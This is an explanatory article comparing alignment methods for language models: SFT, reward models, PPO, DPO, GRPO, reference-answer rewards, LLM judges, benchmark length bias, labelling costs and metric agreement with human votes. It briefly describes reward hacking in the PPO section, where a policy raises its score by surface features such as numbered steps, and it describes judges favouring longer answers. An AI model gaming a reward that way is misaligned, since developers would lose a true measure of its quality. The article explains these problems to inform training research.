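# Aligning language models with reference answers instead of human preference pairs

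## Preference training, and what a reference answer is

A large language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer a question, follow an instruction or decline to help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, a step known as alignment. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer they chose. Collecting these comparisons is expensive. Some developers instead supply one good answer per prompt, the reference answer, and reward the model for writing answers that resemble it or agree with it.

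Preference training with reference answers can be compared with three alternatives: using preference labels from people, using the much cheaper labels that another model produces, and simply training the model to copy good answers. A method may beat copying and still fall short of human labels, so each comparison needs its own evidence.

### Copying an answer

Suppose a user writes: "My basil's leaves are turning yellow. What should I do?" A person writes a good reply: feel the soil, and if it is still damp, stop watering until the top inch dries out. In the first stage of alignment, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce replies like this one. Call the prompt x, the answer y, its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the model in training the policy, π. Training lowers the loss

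L_SFT = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens. For each token, the loss looks up the probability that the policy gave it after the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum and a token with probability 0.05 adds about 3.0, so most of the pressure falls on words the policy did not expect.

The SFT loss doesn't depend on what the policy would have written by itself. A reply that opens "Is the pot waterlogged?" may be just as good as the reference, but it gets no credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares several training methods in one framework, expresses this as a weight on each token. In SFT the weight is always 1, so no answer gets a negative weight. In the sections that follow, "imitation" means SFT.

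### Comparing two answers

The second stage needs judgements, which people can often give more easily than they can write a reply for the model to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. Other developers ask for one choice at a time. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a data point is a prompt, two model-written responses and a crowdworker's label. Both methods produce preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a record of which was judged better.

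Say that answer A tells the basil owner to check the soil, while answer B explains at length that yellowing has many causes. Most labelers would pick A, but some would pick B. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of preference therefore has to deal in probabilities, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets

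P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and A wins with probability 0.69. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters.

Nobody observes these scores directly, so a reward model learns them from the pairs. The reward model is usually the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on a pair with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B. After training, the reward model can score answers no person has seen, though imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose choices were not in their training data 69.6% of the time.

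In the third stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting away from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Raising the reward without improving what it should measure is called reward hacking. For instance, if labelers liked numbered steps, the policy might learn to number its steps whatever they contain. Reward hacking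 can also happen when the reward is built from reference answers.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

PPO also needs a value model, a network about as large as the policy that predicts how much reward to expect, so a run of the pipeline above can involve four networks. Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses some algebra to remove much of this overhead.

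The penalized objective has a known best solution. It is the policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very costly to compute, but Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What is left is a loss on the policy itself:

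L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

If β is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of answer A by 3 and lowered that of B by 2, the bracket equals 0.5 and the policy implicitly gives A a 62% chance of being preferred to B. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, and the push is stronger when the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO removes the separate reward model, the sampling of new answers during training and the reinforcement learning loop, but it still needs the reference model and the preference pairs.

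### Learning from a group of answers

Many methods that use reference answers go back to sampling, but with a simpler algorithm than PPO. Imagine that the policy writes four answers to the basil prompt:

- The first says to check the soil and water less; it earns a reward of 0.9.
- The second gives the same advice amid a lot of padding; it earns 0.6.
- The third suggests more light and some fertilizer; it earns 0.4.
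- The fourth says to water twice a day; it earns 0.1.

The average is 0.5. Subtracting it gives each answer's advantage: +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. A policy-gradient step then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/4) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction that makes answer yᵢ more probable and Aᵢ is its advantage. The step makes the first answer a good deal more likely, the second slightly more, the third slightly less and the fourth a good deal less. The subtraction matters because all four rewards are positive. Without it, this step would also reinforce the advice to water twice a day, only more weakly than the rest. The group average does the job of PPO's value model, so that network can go.

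*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages become 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and puts the penalty for drift directly in the loss. The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 answers per question.

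The division also gives more weight to prompts whose answers receive similar rewards, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the biases of the method. If the four rewards had been 0.52, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.48, the normalized advantages would have been exactly the same, although the rewards would have differed by only a twentieth as much. When the reward is noisy, this can amplify the noise. The original objective can also favour longer answers, a bias that *OR Else* (2026) credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with identifying. If answers get longer after training, the algorithm may therefore be a cause as well as the reward.

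### The reference answer

A reference answer is a single answer that the developer treats as a good response to a prompt. It is different from a reference model, which is the frozen network in the drift penalty. In *Learning from Reference Answers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) train with reference answers but no reference model.

Reference answers come from people, from a stronger model (the teacher), or from existing preference data, where the developer keeps the preferred answer in each pair and discards the other. The source affects how much human labelling a method avoids. Preferred answers taken from existing data depend on comparisons that people or models have already made. A teacher's answer is easy to produce, but the teacher has usually been through preference training, so its answers still depend on earlier human judgements. Only answers that people write from scratch require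 no comparisons, and these are slow to produce.

Reference answers can also produce preference pairs. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes methods such as SPIN that always count the reference answer as better than the policy's own attempt. These methods train on preference pairs even though no human labels which answer is better.

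### Turning a reference answer into a reward

Checking answers against a reference is already routine in mathematics. If the prompt asks for 17 × 6, the reference answer is 102, and a program can check whether the policy's final line agrees. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this practice reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earns a fixed reward, regardless of the working, and any other answer earns zero. However, automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

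The basil prompt has no final line to check, and many different replies would be good. One option is a similarity reward, R(x, y) = sim(y, y*), where y* is the reference answer and sim is a similarity metric. The metric could be BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, or BERTScore, which compares the words' meanings in context. This reward can take values between zero and one, so a reply can get partial credit.

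A second option is a reference-guided judge, a language model that sees the reference answer while it scores or compares the policy's answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, call such judges soft verifiers because the judges extend the main feature of RLVR, a check against a known good answer, to prompts that no program can check. They instruct the judge to use the reference answer to check facts and to see what a successful reply looks like. The judge's choices then become preference pairs for DPO.

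*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test that shows why a judge might need a reference answer. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 of 20 with one. Some of the failures were on problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown had misled it. The test was very small and covered only questions with one right answer.

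A single reference answer covers few of the valid replies to an open-ended prompt. Zheng and colleagues call metrics like BLEU ineffective on such questions, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect enough reference answers to cover all the valid replies. If the reference answer for the basil prompt is about overwatering, the reply suggesting more light and fertilizer will score low, even though it may be sound advice.

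The score has to meet a lower standard in training than in evaluation. Because the reward is compared with the group average, it only has to put a handful of answers to the same prompt in roughly the right order, and its absolute level does not matter. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the update still makes a good reply less likely if it differs from the reference and its group also contains a close match.

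### Helpful, harmless, and how to measure them

Alignment goals usually follow *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. For Ouyang and colleagues, a helpful model helps users solve their task, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that helpfulness includes asking relevant follow-up questions and redirecting ill-informed requests, and that harmlessness means not giving offence or dangerous assistance.

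In practice, labelers do much to define "helpful" and "harmless". For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words themselves. They collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and for harmlessness they asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The two aims can conflict, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is harmful. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training but told labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer.

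Most experiments with reference answers report results on a few public test sets, all of which use a language model as the judge. MT-Bench comes from Zheng and colleagues. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, and *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test set of the same name. AlpacaEval 2 is Dubois and colleagues' length-corrected version of an older set.

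| Test set | Prompts | Judge | Baseline | Result | Treatment of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in 8 categories | GPT-4 | None in the usual scoring | Score from 1 to 10 | None |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | Regression sets the length difference to zero |
| Arena-Hard | 500 hard user prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | Win rate from five-point ratings, in both orders | Optional control for length and formatting |
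| WildBench | 1,024 tasks from real conversations | GPT-4 Turbo with a checklist for each task | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat | Average from −1 to +1, or a separate score per answer | A slight win by a much longer answer can count as a tie |

Length needs this attention because judges favor long answers, even when the extra length adds no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the effect is large even with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Dubois and colleagues prompted the baseline model to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%.

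The correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the answers and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length difference to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the better measure for a training method that makes answers longer, and a large gap between it and the raw rate is a warning that length may be distorting the raw rate.

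Length control does not correct a judge's bias toward particular models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher, and Claude models lower, than human voters did. A policy that has learned to write like a GPT model could gain from the same bias, so it matters which teacher wrote the reference answers.

These test sets also measure helpfulness far more than harmlessness. Lin and colleagues removed toxic conversations when they built WildBench, and Li and colleagues selected Arena-Hard prompts for qualities such as specificity, complexity and domain knowledge. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how a model responds when someone asks for help hurting another person, which has to be tested with prompts written to invite harm.

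## Developers' records: what comparisons and answers cost, and which are used

The main appeal of reference answers is that preference pairs are expensive. Published records support this argument when people label the pairs, but much less when a model labels them or when people have to write the reference answers.

### What human comparisons cost

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the training data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues report about 13,000 training prompts for written answers and 33,000 for ranked answers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking carry much less information than 36 separate judgements, because each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model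 overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together as one training example.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons and 27,540 written answers, or about 51 comparisons for each answer. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was. The conversations averaged about four turns and 800 tokens. A newsletter post, Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, estimated that this data cost about $8 million, or $5.64 per comparison. This is an outsider's estimate, and it replaced an earlier one of $20 million that was based on a miscount of conversation turns, so only its order of magnitude is safe to use. The same post estimated the cost of the whole project at $20–45 million.

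The cost also recurs, because as the chat model improves, its answers become less like those in the reward model's training data. Meta therefore gathered comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest models, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. The reward models were still gaining accuracy from extra data at the end, so the records don't show how many comparisons would have been enough.

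A reference answer does not go out of date in this way, because the metric or judge compares it with whatever the policy generates during training. But it becomes a poor target if the policy starts producing better answers than the reference.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. The project exists because public preference data is still scarce in most languages other than English. Votes are harder to get than prompts. A teacher model could answer all the prompts, but its answers would reflect what it had learned from mostly English data.

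### Separate reward models for help and harm

Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, one reward model may struggle to learn both. Meta gave its annotators separate guidelines for the two goals and trained a reward model for each, starting both from a checkpoint of the chat model. The second goal required another set of labels, another training run and another large network to score the policy's answers.

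During PPO training, the team used the safety score as the reward if they had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers in the test set.

The benefit of the second model was uneven. On Meta's held-out safety comparisons, the safety model picked the preferred answer 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was larger on pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%). On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scored 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. A developer who used only one model would therefore lose less accuracy by choosing the helpfulness model. That model had also trained on some safety data, which may be part of the reason.

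Zhao and colleagues cite these extra models as a reason to try reference answers. Their method, RefAlign, replaces both models with one similarity metric. When the most helpful answer to a prompt is not the safest one, RefAlign needs two reference answers, and a person or a model still has to decide which is more helpful and which is safer.

### How far annotators agree

Part of the money spent on comparisons goes to noisy labels. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77% of the time, so careful selection does not seem to explain the first group's level of agreement.

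*Llama 2* reports agreement between raters using Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When three raters scored the helpfulness of competing answers on a seven-point scale, AC2 was between 0.37 and 0.55. As a rough comparison, 73% agreement between two labelers corresponds to about 0.45 if they would agree on half of all pairs by chance. Agreement was lowest when the two models being compared were of similar quality. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, where agreement might be quite different.

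Raters agreed much more about safety, with an average AC2 of 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers. The average was high partly because most of those answers were harmless, which is easy to agree on. Agreement fell on batches where the models broke the safety rules more often.

Developers have dealt with close calls in different ways. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of its 2022 assistant, which kept a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on offer. Anthropic then gave the remaining comparisons equal weight. Meta kept the close calls and used the recorded strength. It changed the reward model's loss to

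−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m),

where the margin m is larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference. For scores 0.8 apart, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, so training pushes the scores further apart. Meta's helpfulness model still predicted only 54.7% of the choices that annotators called negligible or unsure, against 80.7% of the clearest ones. A near-tie takes an annotator at least as long as an easy choice, and it seems to teach the reward model much less.

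### Judging against writing

If comparisons are expensive and noisy, a developer could ask people to write good answers instead. The objection is that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written.

*Llama 2* reports that many of the researchers on Meta's team first preferred written answers, because these give the model a training signal at every token. They changed their minds because annotators varied a lot as writers, and a model trained on their answers learned to reproduce the poor ones too. The skill of the best writers also limited the model's quality. Annotators seemed to differ less when they compared two answers, and they could reward an answer that was better than anything they would have written. The team also examined 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. It then moved more of its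 annotation effort to comparisons.

This is Meta's account of its own experience. Meta did not describe a trial in which the same annotators spent equal time on each task, and it gave no rate for "often competitive". OpenAI's results point the same way, since labelers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on written answers about 73% of the time. But InstructGPT had learned from both kinds of data, so this result shows that comparisons add something to written answers but doesn't show which is worth more per hour of work.

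A reference answer written by a person is probably not cheaper than a comparison. The answers in Meta's comparisons averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words. By a rough calculation, an annotator who reads 240 words a minute and composes 20 would need about a minute and a half to read two answers and nearly nine minutes to write one, six times as long. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who use BLEU as a training reward in *BLEUBERI*, concede that good reference answers for complex, open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgements.

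Reference answers could still cost less in total, because some methods need few of them. Chang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts. At six comparisons per answer, writing 5,000 answers would take as much work as 30,000 comparisons, about 2% of Meta's total. This comparison favors reference answers, since Meta was building a family of products with up to 70 billion parameters, while Chang and colleagues ran experiments on models of 3 to 8 billion. They also chose their prompts from a pool of 50,000 that already had answers. Even so, a developer who needs only a few thousand answers may be able to afford human writers.

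The ceiling that worried Meta's team also applies to similarity rewards, which score a copy of a mediocre reference answer higher than a better reply.

### What a teacher model charges

When a teacher model writes the answers, each one costs a fraction of a cent. Shi and colleagues paid DeepSeek about $40 for 60,000 answers. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, spent $21.36 to prepare 10,000 prompts for RLVRR, a method that rewards keywords and stylistic features taken from reference answers. Chang and colleagues collected answers from several teachers to the same 50,000 prompts.

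| Purchase | Quantity | Total cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons for Llama 2, as Interconnects estimated | 1,418,091 comparisons | About $8 million | About $5.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, Chang and colleagues | 50,000 answers | $237 | 0.47 cents |
| o4-mini's answers, Chang and colleagues | 50,000 answers | $92.40 | 0.18 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3's answers, Chang and colleagues | 50,000 answers | $23.08 | 0.05 cents |
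| DeepSeek-V3's answers, Shi and colleagues | 60,000 answers | About $40 | 0.07 cents |
| Reward data for RLVRR, Jiang and colleagues | 10,000 prompts | $21.36 | 0.21 cents |

Even Claude's answers cost about a thousandth of the estimated price of a human comparison. They would still be much cheaper if the estimate for Llama 2 were wrong by a factor of ten.

The price of the answers is only part of a method's cost. Chang and colleagues wanted to train on hard prompts, which they identified by comparing the untrained model's attempts with the reference answers, so they needed answers for all 50,000 prompts to choose 5,000. With Claude as the teacher, this would raise the price to nearly five cents per prompt used. Jiang and colleagues spent only $8.33 of their budget on additional reference answers. The rest paid for GPT-4o-mini to list the points an answer should cover, pick out keywords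 and write small programs that check style.

In Shi and colleagues' method, the policy writes five answers to each prompt, and a judge that is given the reference answer compares every answer with every other. That makes 10 comparisons per prompt, or 600,000 for 60,000 prompts. The best and worst answers to each prompt then form a single pair for DPO. A copy of the model in training acts as the judge, so there is no fee for the comparisons, but they use a good deal of computing time.

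The amount of judging can be estimated by assuming prompts of 80 tokens and answers of 400, the averages Chang and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, plus 300 tokens of instructions for the judge. For each comparison, the judge reads the prompt, the instructions, the reference answer and two candidates, about 1,580 tokens in all. Over 600,000 comparisons, it reads about 950 million tokens, roughly 40 times as many as the teacher wrote. Jiang and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini's price as $0.15 per million input tokens. At that rate, the comparisons would cost about $140, more than three times the price of the reference answers. Together, the comparisons and reference answers would cost a tiny fraction of what human labels cost.

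A similarity metric would need only five scores per prompt and no judge.

### Against labels made by a model

Few developers have to choose between using a teacher model's answers and spending millions of dollars on human labels. They can often have a model label the pairs instead, which removes most of the price advantage of using the teacher's answers.

Suppose GPT-4o-mini both writes the reference answers and labels the preference pairs. It costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million tokens written. Writing a 400-token answer to an 80-token prompt then costs about 0.025 cents. Comparing two such answers without a reference means reading about 1,180 tokens and writing a few, which costs about 0.018 cents. A label is therefore slightly cheaper than a reference answer, because labeling mostly uses the cheaper tokens that are read.

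A reference answer is cheaper than comparisons when a prompt needs many labels. Ten comparisons would cost 0.18 cents, about seven times as much as the answer. A developer may also have to label new pairs as the policy changes, but can reuse the same reference answer throughout training. Still, labelling or answering 60,000 prompts costs between $10 and a little over $100, so price is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

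Some alternatives to buying new preference data are free. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists Open-Hermes-Preferences, a public dataset of roughly a million model-labelled pairs. Developers can also download reward models that others have trained, as Chang and colleagues did for their comparison with BLEU.

The quality of labels may matter more than their price. In 2023 Meta asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers that its annotators had already compared, and GPT-4 matched their choices on helpfulness 58.6% of the time. Meta's own helpfulness model matched them 63.2% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is a reminder that model-made labels are cheap partly because nobody checks each one. Reference answers can make the labels more consistent. In Shi and colleagues' tests with 11 models as judges, two judges agreed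 on average 76.6% of the time without a reference answer and 81.4% with one. Judges that share a reference could also share its mistakes, so they may agree more without being more accurate.

### Computing time

A reward also takes computing time whenever training uses it. BLEU only counts matching word sequences, while a reward model passes the whole answer through a neural network. Chang and colleagues timed both on a single example and averaged over 100 runs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters took 39.3 milliseconds and SacreBLEU, a fast version of BLEU, took 0.8, which is the basis for their statement that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster. The version of BLEU they used in training took 4.8 milliseconds, about 8 times faster than the reward model.

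Developers can't use either ratio to predict how much sooner training will finish, because scoring is a small part of the work. Jiang and colleagues timed whole training steps on eight GPUs, with a policy of 3 billion parameters. They used random numbers as the reward to find out how long a step takes when scoring takes almost no time.

| Reward | Seconds per step | Extra time over random rewards |
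|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 121.56 | None |
| BLEU | 122.38 | 0.67% |
| RLVRR | 122.42 | 0.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 128.92 | 6.05% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 131.62 | 8.28% |

Replacing the reward model with BLEU or RLVRR shortens a training step by about 7%. The reward model in this comparison was more than twice as large as the policy. With a larger policy and the same reward model, the percentage saving would probably be smaller, because writing answers and updating the policy would take longer. A developer with few GPUs might value the memory saved more than the time, since a rule-based reward does not need a second large network loaded beside the policy. Some similarity metrics do need a second network, though a smaller one, such as the 750-million-parameter model that BERTScore uses in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

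### Where the preferences went

Teacher answers are cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the comparisons that shaped the teacher.

Meta used its largest Llama 2 chat model to write several answers to each prompt, kept the answer its reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on these answers. *Llama 2* calls the top-scoring answer the "new gold standard" for its prompt. This stage used one answer per prompt and no preference pairs, but the reward model that chose the answers had been trained on more than a million human comparisons.

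Zhao and colleagues used preference comparisons to prepare both sets of reference answers for safety training. The first set consists of preferred answers from an existing preference dataset. Some of those answers were poor, so for the second set they had Llama-3.3-70B write two answers to each of 38,000 prompts and label which was more helpful and which was more harmless. Training the policy requires no pairs, but preparing its reference answers requires a comparison for every prompt.

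The developer who trains the second model still saves money. One company pays for the comparisons, and many others can use the result for a few dollars. This does not show that the field as a whole could do without preference data, because the next generation of teacher models would still need something to learn from. The teacher's preferences may also not suit the second model's users. A teacher whose preference training was mostly in English cannot give a French developer a model that suits French users. The developer would need either French comparisons or answers by French writers.

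The main experiments by Chang and colleagues depend less on earlier preference training than those by Shi and colleagues, because people wrote 45.2% of the original reference answers in Chang and colleagues' pool of 50,000 prompts. Language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

### What developers say they use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all built their early assistants on human comparisons and used written answers mainly as a starting point. Preference training is still the usual choice for prompts that have no checkable answer. Shi and colleagues (2026) call RLHF and its variant with AI-made labels the predominant approach for such prompts.

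Developers rely on reference answers much more where a program can check the result. Shi and colleagues cite the DeepSeek-V3 report and Tulu 3 as examples of training that checks answers against known solutions. According to Chang and colleagues, the Qwen3 team used GRPO on only about 4,000 examples, chosen to be as hard as possible. That is far fewer than Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, though the two figures describe different stages of training.

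Some large developers use reference answers for tasks beyond mathematics and code. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 reports both describe rewards in which a model grades an answer against a reference. Both also keep a reward model that works without a reference, for prompts with no single standard answer. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service lets customers build similar graders for their own tasks. The reports don't isolate the effect of reference grading, so they show that developers find it useful alongside preference training but provide little evidence on whether it could replace preference training.

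Most attempts to do without new preference labels on open-ended prompts have been smaller experiments. Chang et al., Shi et al., and Jiang et al. all used policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters and between 5,000 and 60,000 prompts. At that scale, a teacher model can supply all the answers for less than the price of 50 human comparisons.

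## Agreement studies: does closeness to a reference answer track human choice?

A teacher model can write thousands of reference answers for a few dollars, but they are only useful as a reward if people tend to prefer answers close to them. Researchers can check this without training a model. They take pairs of answers that people have already compared, score each answer's closeness to a reference, and count how often the answer people chose scores higher, compared with 50% for random guessing.

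### Measuring closeness

Suppose the reference answer to the basil prompt is a single sentence: "Let the soil dry out before you water again." Here are two replies, each nine words long. The first copies most of the wording but gets the advice backwards, while the second gives the right advice in different words:

- "Let the soil stay wet before you water again."
- "Wait until the soil is dry, then water it."

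BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ Σₙ log pₙ),

or the geometric mean of the four shares multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP. For an answer of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c > r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

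The "stay wet" reply shares 7 of its 9 words with the reference, 5 of its 8 word pairs, 3 of its 7 triples and 1 of its 6 runs of four. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is 0.43. The correct paraphrase shares four words ("the", "soil", "dry" and "water") and one word pair, but no runs of three or four. BLEU uses the geometric mean of the four fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so the paraphrase scores 0. Most implementations avoid such zeros by smoothing. One common method adds one to every count and every total, which gives 0.53 for the wrong reply and 0.21 for the right one.

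ROUGE comes from research on summarization and puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers. ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the reference's length gives recall, and dividing by the answer's length gives precision. Recall and precision are equal for each of these replies, at 7/9 for the wrong one and 4/9 for the right one.

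METEOR also accepts word stems and synonyms as matches. It combines precision P and recall R as

METEOR = [10PR/(R + 9P)] · [1 − 0.5(chunks/matches)³],

where a chunk is an unbroken run of matching words. The first factor gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and the second lowers the score when the matches are scattered.

BERTScore compares vectors instead of spellings. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding text, and the similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). If the answer has n words wᵢ and the reference has m words w*ⱼ, then

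R = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(wᵢ, w*ⱼ),
P = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, w*ⱼ),
F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

To compute recall, the metric matches each reference word to the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities. Real values depend on the network, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the nine reference words have best matches of 0.60, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.70, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.60 in the paraphrase. Recall is then 0.74, because "before" gets partial credit for "until" and "let" for "wait". In the wrong reply, seven words match almost perfectly, averaging 0.93. "Dry" may still have a similarity of 0.75 with "wet", since words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. If "out" scores 0.50, recall is 0.86.

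| Metric | "Stay wet" (wrong) | "Wait until" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.43 | 0 |
| BLEU with smoothing | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| METEOR | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore recall, invented similarities | 0.86 | 0.74 |

BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference answers that contain it, so a word in every reference has a weight of 0, and a word in one reference out of a hundred has a weight of 4.6.

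Recall has a weakness as a training reward because longer answers rarely score lower, since each extra word may match one in the reference. Precision does fall when an answer adds irrelevant words. Zhao and colleagues use recall as their reward and think this probably contributes to the longer answers their models write after training.

A simpler option is to turn each whole text into one vector and take the cosine between the two vectors. Length then has little direct effect, but replacing "dry" with "wet" may barely change the vector.

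All five scores in the table favor the wrong reply. This example is unusually hard because the wrong reply differs from the reference by only two words. Real answers often run to hundreds of words, and a good one may share more names, numbers and technical terms with the reference than a bad one. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough for the scores to match human choices.

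### BLEU and the votes of Chatbot Arena users

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They removed ties and very short or long texts, then drew 900 conversations at random. Nine models wrote reference answers. The researchers dropped prompts that any of these models declined to answer, which left 889 conversations.

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
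|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
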